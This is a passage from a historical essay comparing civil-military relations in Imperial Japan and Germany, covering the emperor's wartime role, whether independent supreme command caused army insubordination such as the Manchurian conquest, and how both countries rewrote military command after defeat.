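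Maruyama's argument is more convincing where the evidence predates the trial. In February 1943 a member of the Diet asked Tōjō whether his new powers amounted to a dictatorship. Tōjō replied that he shone only in the emperor's light and that without it he would be no better than a pebble. He had a political reason to be modest, but he was not facing prosecution. Notes of the 1941 meetings also show ministers passing the decision to one another while they still had a choice. The courtroom evidence probably exaggerates how helpless the leaders were, but they had developed the habit of disclaiming decisions well before the trial.

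### An active emperor or a constitutional monarch?

If Maruyama was right about the empty centre, the emperor was largely a symbol, and the doctrine of independent supreme command left the army under nobody's control. The historian Herbert Bix has argued instead that the emperor was an active wartime leader. If Bix is right, the army had a commander who approved of much of what it did.

In November 1945 the Japanese government adopted the view that the emperor had acted as a constitutional monarch, and his monologue supports it. He said that he could not refuse to approve a cabinet decision for war, and that a veto would have caused a violent revolt at home. He counted only two political initiatives in his career, the rebuke of Tanaka and the suppression of the 1936 revolt.

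The emperor recorded the monologue in March and April 1946, shortly before the Tokyo trial opened. General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, had already decided not to prosecute him, but the emperor could not be sure the decision would last. When the text appeared in 1990, historians disagreed about whether he had meant it as a defence. Wakabayashi thought the emperor had wanted to deny responsibility but had not planned to send the text to MacArthur. In 1997, however, the Japanese broadcaster NHK found an English version among the papers of Bonner Fellers, one of MacArthur's aides, which makes it much more likely that the emperor intended it for the Americans.

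The emperor's claim to have intervened so rarely is also hard to accept. He restrained Shirakawa in 1932, tried to stop the Rehe attack in 1933, imposed an army minister in 1939 and reopened the decision for war in 1941. In September 1944 Prime Minister Koiso wanted to offer Chiang Kai-shek's Chinese government concessions in return for peace. The emperor asked whether this would look weak and what would happen to the island of Hainan, and Wakabayashi regards his response as a veto.

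There is also good evidence that the emperor involved himself in operations. In early 1942 he pressed Sugiyama four times to send more troops against Bataan in the Philippines, and in August 1943 he scolded him for failing to stop the Americans in the Solomon Islands. Satō Kenryō, a senior officer in the army ministry, later said that every troop movement in the war with China rested on the emperor's orders. This claim is too sweeping and was convenient for an army officer to make, but it is a reminder that the emperor's approval had a practical role in the command system.

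The Imperial Household Agency published its official record of the emperor's life in 2014. In *The Showa Emperor repeatedly advocated for the necessity of rearmament*, McNeill (2025) interviewed the journalist Kitano Ryūichi about this and other new sources. The record fills 61 volumes and draws on about 3,000 documents, but it rarely quotes the emperor directly. The historian Yamada Akira complains that it consistently presents him as a lover of peace and passes over evidence to the contrary. The record is therefore more useful for finding out whom he met, and when, than for judging what he wanted.

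The diary of Hyakutake Saburō, grand chamberlain from 1936 to 1944, is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and for himself. On 13 October 1941, the day after Oikawa left the decision to Konoe, Hyakutake noted that a senior court official thought the emperor had already prepared himself for war. Kido's diary for that day records the emperor discussing a declaration of war and how Japan might eventually end the war, perhaps with the Vatican's help. These entries are difficult to reconcile with the idea that the emperor merely approved what others gave him, though they do not prove that he wanted to fight, since four days later he still had Tōjō reconsider.

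Kitano told McNeill that the emperor was not a pawn of the military, but that he was an active war leader only at times. Kitano agrees with the writer Hosaka Masayasu that the emperor's first concern was to preserve the imperial line, and that he would accept either war or peace to do so. This probably explains the emperor's behaviour better than the simpler views of him as a pawn or a constant war leader. It also fits Wakabayashi's conclusion that he supported expansion against weaker neighbours as long as it did not lead to a war Japan might lose. If Wakabayashi is right, the emperor often failed to stop the army because he objected more to the risks it took than to its aims.

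The emperor expressed some regret after the war. Tajima Michiji, who headed the Imperial Household Agency, kept notes of their conversations over nearly five years. Inquirer's *Japan's Hirohito 'prevented from voicing remorse over war'* (2019) reports that these notes fill 18 notebooks and show that the emperor wanted to use the word "remorse" in a 1952 speech. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru had the passage taken out. The emperor told Tajima that he had much to regret himself, and that the army, the government and the people had all been wrong to overlook *gekokujō*.

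## Whether the law caused the insubordination

People who blame the independence of supreme command for the Japanese army's disobedience usually combine two claims. One is that officers learned to act without permission because the law let no minister give them a military order. The other is that governments could not stop them because the law gave the cabinet no authority to halt an operation or remove the officer who had started it.

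If the law made officers disobey, insubordination in Japan should have been rare before the country created an independent general staff in 1878 and much more common afterward. It should have been similarly common in Germany, and less common in countries where ministers controlled the army. If the law only kept governments from responding, officers might have disobeyed anywhere, but Japan and Germany should have been slower than other countries to stop them.

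The army's legal independence from the cabinet does not fully explain why officers disobeyed their own superiors, because the law did not free them from the army's chain of command. In 1931 the General Staff had the authority to command the Kwantung Army, but officers there acted without waiting for its orders. Something besides the constitution had weakened discipline inside the army.

### Other explanations

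Danny Orbach compares the Japanese state to software with bugs, flaws that make a program fail only under certain conditions. Godart lists three: the haziness of the emperor's wishes, the difficulty of punishing or reversing conquest, and the lack of any agreed limit to expansion, which left ambitious officers unsatisfied with whatever Japan already held. The law of command had some connection with the haziness of the emperor's wishes but none with the officers' desire for more territory.

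Orbach traces most of the bugs to the problems of rapid modernization and does not think that Japan's leaders were following a long-term plan for empire, according to New Books Network's *Danny Orbach, "Curse on This Country"*. His theory, which also gives weight to the example of the *shishi*, explains a lot, but it is hard to test because the main evidence for a culture of rebellion is the rebellions themselves. Maruyama's theory of a system of irresponsibility is hard to test for the same reason.

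Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), explained insubordination in the two countries differently. He thought civilians control an army best by leaving military matters to professional officers, who in return stay out of politics. By this standard the German army came close to the ideal before 1914, and control broke down when Hindenburg and Ludendorff began to make policy during the First World War. Japan's officers had never been politically neutral, because they had inherited the warrior class's claim to rule. The law made this worse, since it restricted civilians much more than officers.

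Huntington's ideal resembles what officers in both empires demanded, an area of authority that politicians left alone. But he wanted statesmen to set its limits, whereas from 1907 the Japanese services could decide in the first instance what counted as a command matter. He also judged the prewar German army too favorably, since in July 1914 its chief of staff encouraged Austria-Hungary to fight while the chancellor was trying to restrain it.

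Alternatively, the law may have worked tolerably well while its makers were alive. By 1928 nearly all the elder statesmen were dead, including Yamagata, the army's most powerful patron. The dates fit this explanation, but the elder statesmen's control had never been complete. Even Yamagata had failed to prevent the crisis over Uehara's two divisions in 1912.

Many officers also resented the disarmament of the 1920s. This helps explain the violence in Tokyo, since five of the seven men on the rebels' list in 1936 were there partly because of the London naval treaty. It explains less about Manchuria, where Kōmoto's and Ishiwara's aims had little to do with the size of the army. Germany had a comparable revolt after its own disarmament, when a naval brigade that the government wanted to disband marched on Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920. The monarchy and its command prerogative had disappeared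 more than a year earlier.

### Fifty years under much the same law

Saigō Tsugumichi sailed to Taiwan against orders in 1874, four years before Japan had an independent general staff. There were a few serious cases of insubordination in the fifty years after 1878. The murder of Korea's queen in 1895 is a poor example of independent command, because its organizer, Miura Gorō, was a retired general serving as Japan's envoy in Seoul and answered to the foreign minister. In October 1914 the navy occupied Germany's Caroline, Mariana and Marshall islands in the Pacific. Nicholas Anderson (2024), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that governments had not ordered, classes all three actions as unauthorized.

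Between June 1928 and February 1936, officers carried out or attempted at least eight major acts of defiance. They murdered Zhang Zuolin, Prime Minister Inukai and General Nagata, planned two coups in 1931, attacked at Mukden, crossed the Yalu without sanction and occupied central Tokyo. The law had not shifted in the army's favour shortly before this period. In one respect it was less favourable than in 1905, because the rule that service ministers had to be active-duty officers was not in force during any of these acts.

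A law that had existed for half a century cannot by itself explain a surge of disobedience in 1928. It may have become dangerous only when combined with changes such as the deaths of the elder statesmen, the depression and the Chinese Nationalists' advance towards Manchuria.

The navy's record also weakens the case that the law caused the insubordination. The navy operated under the same law, and Godart asks whether it was less rebellious than the army and, if so, why. Naval officers took part in killing Inukai, and the navy had acted without orders when it seized German islands in the Pacific in 1914. But nothing it did in the 1930s compares with the Kwantung Army's conquest of Manchuria. This may be partly because the navy had no garrison stationed for years on a land frontier beside a weak and divided neighbour.

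### Why Germany had no Kwantung Army

Most German soldiers were stationed in Germany, whose main land borders were with France, Russia and Austria-Hungary. A colonel who staged an incident on the French or Russian border would have risked a war with a great power. Anderson notes that the Kwantung Army, by contrast, faced troops who had orders not to fight back.

Wilhelm II involved himself in officers' careers much more than Hirohito did, for example by removing Waldersee from the General Staff. An officer who started a war without permission would have had to answer to a monarch who regarded command as his own. This made insubordination risky, but it did not protect against bad decisions by Wilhelm himself.

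Germans seized territory overseas without orders, but the best-known of them were civilians. Anderson counts four such acquisitions, all in 1884 and 1885. One was South-West Africa, now Namibia, where the trader Adolph Lüderitz annexed land. Another was in East Africa, where Carl Peters led a colonial society. Anderson recounts that Bismarck kept Peters's first claims, but that Wilhelm gave up later ones in Kenya and Uganda in 1890 to avoid a conflict with Britain.

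### South-West Africa, 1904

The nearest German parallel to the Kwantung Army's conduct is the campaign against the Herero in German South West Africa. The Herero rose against German rule in January 1904. Governor Theodor Leutwein, who commanded the colonial troops and answered to civilian officials in Berlin, wanted to defeat them and then negotiate. Wilhelm instead gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha, against the advice of Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow. Trotha took his orders from the emperor and the General Staff.

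After a battle at the Waterberg in August, Trotha's troops drove the Herero into the Omaheke desert and kept them from returning to water. On 2 October, without first asking Berlin, he proclaimed that his men would shoot any Herero found within German borders and would no longer take in women and children. In late November Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, told Bülow that he sympathized with Trotha's aim but did not think Trotha could achieve it. Bülow asked Wilhelm to withdraw the proclamation, and about two weeks later the emperor ordered Trotha to spare those who surrendered. Trotha complied, but by then much of the Herero population was dead, and nearly half of the prisoners taken afterwards died in camps.

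The historian Isabel Hull argues in *Absolute Destruction* (2005) that Berlin did not order this genocide in advance. She traces it to the army's ordinary habits, above all its insistence on completely destroying the enemy's forces, which became more extreme when the army failed to win quickly. The law contributed by shielding those habits from outside criticism. She compares the German army with the British army in the South African War of 1899 to 1902, when tens of thousands of civilians also died in camps. After protests in Parliament and the press, British ministers transferred the camps to civilian officials, and the death rate fell sharply.

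Hull's comparison is good evidence that independent command made atrocities harder to stop, but weaker evidence that it caused disobedience. Wilhelm had given Trotha very wide discretion, and Trotha obeyed when the emperor finally overruled him. Bülow's difficulty was having to persuade the emperor before anyone could stop Trotha.

### Conquest without orders under civilian control

British officers could be as disobedient as Japanese ones. In early 1843 General Charles Napier of the East India Company conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, without authorization. The company's directors condemned him and called for the territory to be returned. Prime Minister Robert Peel privately thought the affair disgraceful, but Britain kept Sind. William Gladstone, a member of the cabinet, later explained that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it" (quoted in Anderson).

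Historians of empire call this sort of place a "turbulent frontier". Local commanders see dangers and opportunities around them that look much less urgent from the capital. Anderson turns the idea into a general theory:

1. An officer on the frontier knows more about local conditions than his government and wants different things from it.
2. He expects his country to support him whatever he has done, so he takes risks that he would otherwise avoid.
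3. Once he has taken the territory, the government has already paid for the conquest, the public supports the soldiers, and withdrawal looks humiliating.
4. The government therefore tends to keep the territory unless doing so risks a war or severe economic isolation.

Anderson collected 258 cases in which great powers took territory between 1816 and 2014 and looked for evidence of who had ordered each one. Of the 251 he could classify, 55 (22%) were unauthorized. Britain had 20, France 19, Russia 7, Germany and Japan 4 each, and the United States 1. *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, an earlier article by Anderson, had put the share at nearly 25%.

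| Condition | Share of acquisitions that were unauthorized |
|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 38% |
| Considerable risk of trouble with another power | 9% |
| Little such risk | 32% |

Telegraphs became more common over time and reached nearby places first, so Anderson also compared the cases while controlling for date and distance. His other controls were wartime, the state's power and capacity, and whether it was a democracy. A telegraph station still made an acquisition 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorized, and risk made it 14 points less likely. Democracy made no clear difference. The telegraph result held in all his checks, but the risk result was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 cases occurred.

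These figures make it hard to argue that officers disobeyed mainly because the law put them beyond civilian control. They are not conclusive, because Anderson did not record who legally commanded each army, and ministers in a democracy do not necessarily control its soldiers. The national totals are also a poor measure of rates of disobedience, since Britain and France had far more frontiers than Japan. Anderson includes only successful acquisitions, so the data leave out officers whose governments made them give the land back, as well as Kōmoto, who committed a murder but took no territory. This is a serious limitation for judging the law of command, because the main question is whether a government could refuse to accept what its officers had done.

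Manchuria is unusual among the 55 cases. It is the last of them, and it came sixteen years after the one before it, France's seizure of Cameroon. Only seven of the unauthorized acquisitions combined a telegraph connection with considerable risk, a description that fits Manchuria well. Anderson blames the army's independence under the constitution rather than slow communications. But he gives the Japanese term for the right of supreme command as *dokudan senkō*, which means acting on one's own initiative, when the correct term is *tōsuiken*. The difference matters because staff officers' freedom from their own generals came from military habit, not from Articles 11 and 12.

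Anderson's best comparison is with Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia. In September 1919 the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio and disgruntled Italian soldiers seized the port against orders from Rome, with help from much of the military. Many Italians wanted to keep it, but the government gave it up because France, Britain and above all the United States would not accept the seizure. Italy had telegraphs and a government that was supposed to control its army, yet its soldiers behaved much as the Kwantung Army did twelve years later.

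Soldiers may have acted without their civilian superiors' orders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950, according to data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that Anderson cites. In 1983, for example, the Nigerian general Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad against his president's orders. Such cases suggest that weak civilian control still matters even when a president can reach his generals by telephone, though that weakness need not come from a constitution.

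### Officers in the cabinet

Another statistical study, Peter White's *Generals in the Cabinet* (2021), compared countries by the number and type of posts that officers held in cabinets and state councils. White tested three ideas about how this affects a country's likelihood of starting a conflict: officers might favour force, they might be cautious because they know the harm it does, or governments in which officers and civilians share power might make worse decisions. He found the strongest support for the third.

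*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) found that states under military governance were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. This casts doubt on the idea that soldiers are naturally cautious about war. One possible explanation is that officers are more careful when civilians can punish them for failed adventures.

White's result is consistent with the evasions of Japan's ministers in October 1941. But he and Sechser measured how often states start conflicts, not how often soldiers disobey. A country in a dangerous region may also bring more officers into its government because it expects a war, in which case the danger partly explains their presence.

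### Starting and stopping

| Case | Who controlled the army in law | Did the commander have orders? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sind, 1843 | Ministers and the company's directors | No | Condemned the conquest but kept it |
| South-West Africa, 1904 | The emperor | A free hand, but no specific approval for the proclamation | Withdrew the proclamation after about two months |
| Fiume, 1919 | The Italian government | No | Gave up the city the following year |
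| Manchuria, 1931 | The emperor | No | Tried to limit the advance, then accepted it |

The law explains little about why Japanese officers began to disobey. Saigō disobeyed before it existed, decades then passed with few incidents, and British and Italian soldiers acted similarly without such a law. It did give officers a good excuse, but the rebels of 1936 used much the same excuse against their own generals. The emperor's vagueness therefore probably mattered more than the exact boundary between the cabinet and the general staff.

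The law explains much more about why governments failed to stop disobedience than about why it began. Peel had authority over Napier but no telegraph to India. By six in the evening on 19 September 1931, Minami had relayed that morning's cabinet decision to the Kwantung Army by telegraph. When the troops kept advancing, Wakatsuki had no authority to order them to halt or to dismiss their commander. In 1904 Bülow likewise had to work through the Kaiser while people were dying in the desert.

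The failure to punish officers afterwards had more to do with politics. Napier's case shows that a government with full authority may also keep what a disobedient general has won. The Japanese public was enthusiastic about the conquest of Manchuria, and Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats in the election of February 1932. The law still made punishment more dangerous for Wakatsuki than for Peel, because the Japanese army could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and the British army could not.

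Legal command over the army might not have been enough to save Wakatsuki's policy. The Italian government needed more than a year to deal with Fiume, even with three great powers insisting that it act. The other powers did little about Manchuria, and in December 1931 the Soviet Union, whose intervention the Japanese cabinet had feared, proposed a non-aggression pact. Once that danger had receded, a cabinet with full authority might well have chosen to keep the territory. The cabinet's best chance of stopping the conquest was in the first few days, when the ministers still wanted to stop it and the army held only the towns along the railway.

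## How both countries rewrote command after defeat

Germany first put its armed forces under a responsible government in October 1918, when it was about to lose the war. On 29 September Hindenburg and Ludendorff told Wilhelm II that Germany could not win. They demanded an armistice and a government that included the Reichstag's parties. According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Germany)* (2016), the two commanders wanted others to take responsibility for ending the war. The new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, also needed reform because President Woodrow Wilson would not grant an armistice without it.

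The generals soon regretted what they had asked for, rejected Wilson's terms and telegraphed the troops to fight on. On 25 October Prince Max threatened to resign unless the emperor changed the high command, writing that a "double government" could not make peace (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Vom Kaiserreich zur Republik*, 2018). Ludendorff left the next day, but Hindenburg stayed.

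### The reform of October 1918

The Reichstag passed the reform on the day Ludendorff left, and it took effect on 28 October. The wording survives in Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Verfassung*, an index to the Reichstag's records:

| Article | Change |
|---|---|
| 11 | Declaring war and making peace require the consent of the Federal Council and the Reichstag |
| 15 | The chancellor needs the Reichstag's confidence and answers for all the emperor's politically significant acts |
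| 17 | Responsibility no longer depends on the chancellor's countersignature |
| 53, 64, 66 | The chancellor or a war minister countersigns officers' appointments |
| 66 | War ministers answer to the Reichstag for the administration of their troops |

Under the new Article 15, the chancellor had to answer for politically significant orders even if he had not signed them. A separate order put the Military Cabinet back under the Prussian war ministry.

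The reform did not require anyone to tell the chancellor about operations in advance. On 27 October the government assured Wilson that it now controlled the military. The same day, the naval command confirmed a secret order to attack the British fleet, and two days later Admiral Franz von Hipper passed it to his squadrons. Neither the government nor the Reichstag knew about the order. The crews believed their officers meant to sink the fleet rather than surrender it, and they refused to sail. Their mutiny grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy on 9 November.

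### The Weimar constitution

The republic's constitution of August 1919 gave supreme command to an elected president. Article 50 required the chancellor or a minister to countersign all his orders, explicitly including those to the armed forces. The Prussian crown had avoided countersignature for military commands by arguing that they were not "acts of government", and the new wording ruled that out. Going to war now required a law. The constitution also abolished military courts except in wartime and aboard warships, so an officer in Colonel Reuter's position would have faced civilian judges.

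A single defence ministry replaced the Prussian war ministry and the imperial navy office. The historian Mulligan argues that officers and republican politicians both wanted a more centralized state, though for different reasons. Officers thought centralization would make Germany stronger abroad.

Werberg and Köckert (2022), in *Einleitung zum Themenschwerpunkt Reichswehr*, list other Reichswehr innovations that today's German army takes for granted. Soldiers swore an oath to the constitution, and their minister answered to parliament. Enlisted men elected representatives who could raise complaints about pay, welfare and discipline.

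### Why the Reichswehr kept its autonomy

The republic's army and navy, the Reichswehr, nevertheless largely ran their own affairs. The historian Ziemke traces this to the revolution, when the army gave up its subordination to the emperor and became an "autonomous partner in the republic". The government needed troops against left-wing uprisings and could not dictate terms to the army.

The turning point came in March 1920, when a naval brigade marched on Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. General Walther Reinhardt, the head of the army, wanted to use force against the brigade. General Hans von Seeckt objected that the troops might not obey and that the army could break apart. The government accepted Seeckt's advice (Keller 2023, *Frühlingsgefühle*) and fled the capital. A general strike did much to defeat the putsch. Reinhardt then resigned, and Seeckt took his place.

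The courts were not much firmer. Of the leading conspirators, only Traugott von Jagow, the putschists' interior minister, went to prison. *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*, from German History in Documents and Images, says he was free again after a few years.

Keller thinks the army might have developed differently under Reinhardt. Reinhardt was not a convinced republican and mainly wanted a strong army and Germany's old borders. But he made concessions to the governing parties because he thought he needed them for this. He replaced officers' shoulder straps, a hated symbol of rank, with plain stripes on the sleeve, and some in the army threatened him with violence for it. Recruiters sometimes asked trade unions about applicants. Seeckt ended this outreach to the republic's supporters. Keller also cites the legal historian Patrick Oliver Heinemann, who found that the army protected itself with "paralegal"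 special rights it had invented.

The ministers had more authority than they used. According to HistoryNet, the first two, Gustav Noske and Otto Gessler, regularly deferred to Seeckt even on broad questions about the army's role. But Gessler won when he insisted, and in October 1926 Seeckt had to resign for letting a grandson of Wilhelm II take part in manoeuvres without telling Gessler. Werberg and Köckert warn that historians have seldom tested the familiar description of the Reichswehr as a "state within the state", and Seeckt's resignation is a reason to use it carefully.

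The law lost much of its value once generals held the political offices too. Hindenburg became president in 1925, and in January 1928 Wilhelm Groener, a retired general, replaced Gessler. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The New Minister of the Reichswehr, Wilhelm Groener (left), with his Predecessor*, Groener could report to Hindenburg without going through the cabinet. Direct access had thus returned, although the minister who had it was formally responsible to parliament. In a 1930 letter quoted in German History in Documents and Images' *Wilhelm Groener with Officers During Military Maneuvers in Thuringia and Bavaria*, Groener boasted that in German politics "not a brick" could move without the Reichswehr having a say.

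Adolf Hitler removed what remained of these safeguards. In August 1934 he combined the offices of president and chancellor, and the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered soldiers to swear allegiance to Hitler personally. In February 1938 Hitler took direct command of all the forces. The decree, which General Wilhelm Keitel drafted, made the ministry's armed forces office Hitler's military staff (Bundesarchiv, *Entwurf und Reinfassung des Erlasses über die Führung der Wehrmacht*). A politician now firmly controlled the army, but no parliament, court or minister could restrain him.

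### Command under the Basic Law

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, at first barely mentioned soldiers because the country had none. When West Germany created a new army, the Bundeswehr, in 1955, its politicians wanted to avoid repeating two failures. The empire had left the army outside civilian control, and Hitler had used his control of it without limit. They therefore divided authority over the army among several institutions when they amended the Basic Law in 1956 and again in 1968.

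Article 65a gives command in peacetime to the defence minister. The president has no power of command, and his appointments of officers need a countersignature. Under Article 115b, command passes to the chancellor in a state of defence, meaning an armed attack or the immediate threat of one. Normally the Bundestag, the elected chamber, must declare a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. The chancellor is then in charge of both diplomacy and military operations, as only Wilhelm II was in 1914. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so this transfer of command is untested.

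Article 87a requires the budget to show the forces' size and general organization. If parliament passes no budget, Article 111 lets the government maintain existing institutions and meet existing obligations, but not start new programmes. Bismarck would have found it much harder to pay for Roon's regiments under these rules, and the Federal Constitutional Court could have ruled on his gap theory. Germany is again debating the size of its army. A law in force since January 2026 requires young men to answer a questionnaire about military service, but the government cannot restore compulsory service without another vote in the Bundestag.

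Article 87a also bars the forces from acting for purposes other than defence unless the Basic Law expressly allows it. They may fight armed insurgents inside Germany if the police cannot cope, but must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. After Zabern, the emperor had regulated the army's use against civilians by an order that he could withdraw, whereas changing Article 87a requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

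### Parliament's eyes inside the army

Article 45a gives the Bundestag a permanent defence committee with the powers of a committee of inquiry. A quarter of the committee's members can force an investigation, so the governing parties cannot prevent one by outvoting the opposition.

Article 45b adds a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, an idea the Germans took from Sweden. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior. The commissioner can demand documents and visit units without notice, but cannot give orders or punish anyone. More than 2,000 petitions arrive in a typical year. Eva Högl, commissioner until 2025, reported that the Bundeswehr had 181,174 soldiers at the end of 2024, slightly fewer than a year earlier, although the government wanted 203,000. The office protects individual soldiers and also gives deputies information about the armed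 forces that does not depend on the minister.

The commissioner also makes soldiers less likely to suffer for complaining. At Zabern, the army had jailed three recruits for repeating what their lieutenant said.

The Soldiers Act of 1956 changed the duty of obedience. A soldier must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime, and need not obey one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. A soldier who commits a crime on orders is guilty if he knew it was a crime or if this was obvious. The old German military code had also punished subordinates who obeyed orders they knew were criminal, but the new law explicitly requires them to refuse. It does not excuse soldiers who disobey because they think they understand the nation's interests better than the government does, which was how Japan's rebels of 1936 had justified themselves.

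### The ruling of 1994

The Basic Law did not clearly state who could send troops abroad. In the early 1990s the government sent ships to the Adriatic, aircrews to monitor the airspace over Bosnia and soldiers to Somalia. Opposition deputies challenged the deployments in the Constitutional Court. On 12 July 1994 the court held that Germany could join such missions, but the Bundestag normally had to consent before armed forces took part. The government may act first in an emergency, but must obtain consent quickly and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses.

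No article stated this rule explicitly. The court inferred it from the constitution's provisions on the forces as a whole, and from a German tradition since 1918 of involving parliament in decisions about war. The short-lived amendment of Article 11 therefore helped to shape German law more than seventy years later. The government's lawyers made the serious objection that foreign policy belongs to the executive and that allies need to know whether Germany will act. A 2005 law met part of this concern with a faster procedure for small missions. It also lets the Bundestag withdraw its consent, but deputies can only accept or reject the government's proposal.

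Party loyalty weakens this check. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops to support the American campaign in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence. He won by 336 to 326, and several deputies who opposed the deployment voted for him to save the government. Even so, the deputies voted in public before the troops left, which the Reichstag could not do in July 1914.

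### Kunduz and the major who refused

The hardest test of accountability came in Afghanistan. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz, had American aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked, killing dozens of people, many of them civilians. The defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, initially denied that civilians had died. Jung had moved to another ministry by the time the press revealed that the defence ministry had received evidence of civilian deaths early on. His successor as defence minister dismissed the Bundeswehr's top general and a senior civil servant, and Jung resigned from the cabinet. The Bundestag's defence committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry.

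Civilian federal prosecutors, however, dropped the case against Klein in 2010, accepting that he had believed only insurgents were near the tankers. He later became a general. The outcome resembles Reuter's acquittal, except that fellow soldiers did not make the decision. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate.

The right to refuse orders also extends further than the Soldiers Act suggests. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would help the American war in Iraq. A military disciplinary court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the penalty on grounds of freedom of conscience. This rule is generous for an army, but it does not protect an officer who starts a war on his own initiative.

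### Japan's civilian ministers

Japan at first gave up armed forces altogether. Article 9 of the constitution that took effect in May 1947 renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining "land, sea, and air forces". The emperor lost all powers of government, including supreme command.

Article 66 of Japan's postwar constitution requires the prime minister and all other ministers to be civilians. The rule resulted from a change to Article 9, which bans military forces. In the summer of 1946, a parliamentary committee under Ashida Hitoshi added a phrase linking the ban to the aim of the article's first paragraph. Members of the Far Eastern Commission, which set Allied policy for Japan, noticed that the phrase might allow forces for self-defence. They insisted that if Japan ever had soldiers again, none should sit in its cabinet. Japanese had no settled word for "civilian", so the Diet adopted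 a new one, *bunmin*.

This reverses the active-duty rule by keeping every serving officer out of the cabinet. The government has interpreted the article as allowing retired members of the postwar forces to serve in it. Nakatani Gen, a former army officer, first took charge of defence in 2001, but he had left the army long before and made his career as an elected politician.

The prime minister can also dismiss any minister at will, and the cabinet is collectively responsible to the Diet. A prime minister opposed by a minister like Tōjō could now remove him the same day and appoint any willing civilian.

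Japan began to rearm in 1950, during the Korean War, and created the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The Self-Defense Forces Law gives the prime minister supreme command on the cabinet's behalf, with the defence minister directing the forces under the prime minister. The Diet must approve an order to fight an attacker, in advance unless the emergency is too urgent to wait. Anyone who commands a unit without proper authority can be imprisoned for up to three years, or up to seven if the forces are already fighting an invasion. The postwar constitution forbids special tribunals, so an officer who moved troops without authorization, as Hayashi did in 1931, would now be tried in the ordinary courts.

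### Remedies and the failures they answer

| Decision | What had gone wrong | Germany's remedy | Japan's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and budget | Prussia's crown paid for regiments without a lawful budget | The budget must show the forces' strength | A law fixes personnel numbers; the Diet passes the budget |
| Orders | No minister answered for unsigned orders | The minister or chancellor commands | The prime minister commands for the cabinet |
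| General staff | Chiefs went straight to the monarch | The senior general reports to the minister | The chiefs of staff report to the minister |
| Service ministers | Japan's army withheld its minister | One minister, who may hold no other paid office | Ministers must be civilians |
| Conduct towards civilians | A court-martial acquitted Reuter | Ordinary criminal courts; the parliamentary commissioner | Ordinary courts |
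| War plans | Bethmann Hollweg did not know about Liège | The minister commands the planners; the defence committee can investigate | The minister approves the plans |
| Action abroad | The cabinet could not halt the Kwantung Army | The Bundestag's prior consent | Cabinet orders; the Diet's approval for defensive war |
| Mutiny | The Japanese army judged its own rebels | Ordinary criminal courts | Ordinary courts |
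| Last word | The emperor stayed silent or gave way | Parliament and the Constitutional Court | A cabinet responsible to the Diet |

Japan's courts play a weaker role in this system than Germany's do. They have generally avoided ruling on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so most limits on the forces' use depend on the cabinet's interpretation and the Diet's votes. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to permit Japan, in some circumstances, to defend an ally under attack. The Diet passed corresponding laws in 2015, but the text of the article has not changed since 1947.

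### Officers and officials in Tokyo

For decades Japan also relied on civil servants to control officers. From 1952 an internal instruction kept officers from dealing directly with the Diet or other ministries, and senior civilian officials advised the minister on the military chiefs' proposals. Critics distinguished this "control by officials" from control by elected politicians. Voters cannot remove an official, though he may know more about the army than a minister who stays for a year.

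In 1965 a Socialist deputy revealed that officers had secretly studied how Japan would respond to a new war in Korea. Their study, known as the Mitsuya plan, covered the legislature's work as well as the military's, with dozens of emergency laws for the Diet to pass quickly. The scandal led politicians to avoid the subject for years. In July 1978 the country's senior officer, General Kurisu Hiroomi, said publicly that the forces might have to act outside the law to respond to a surprise attack. The head of the defence agency removed him within days. Kurisu had identified a real gap, and the agency began to study emergency legislation, but the Diet did not pass the main laws until 2003 and 2004.

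The next general to lose his post was Tamogami Toshio, the air force's chief of staff, who had challenged the government's account of history. In October 2008 he won three million yen in an essay contest run by a hotel company. His essay denied that Japan had been an aggressor and suggested that Soviet agents, not Kōmoto, had probably killed Zhang Zuolin. Defence Minister Hamada Yasukazu dismissed him the day the result came out, and officers could no longer bring down the cabinet in response.

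The ministry retired Tamogami with his full allowance instead of holding a disciplinary hearing, where he wanted to argue his case. More than ninety other members of the air force had entered the same contest. His removal was quick and clearly lawful, but it did not establish how widely other officers shared his views.

By then officials had lost some authority. The defence ministry's former top civil servant, Moriya Takemasa, had been caught taking bribes from a military contractor. The Diet abolished the senior advisers' posts in 2009, and in June 2015 it gave the military chiefs and the civilian bureau heads equal standing in advising the minister. The civilian operations bureau closed that October, and its work went to the joint staff. Opponents thought this removed a safeguard against the military. The government replied that civilian control meant control by politicians, who needed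 to hear military advice directly.

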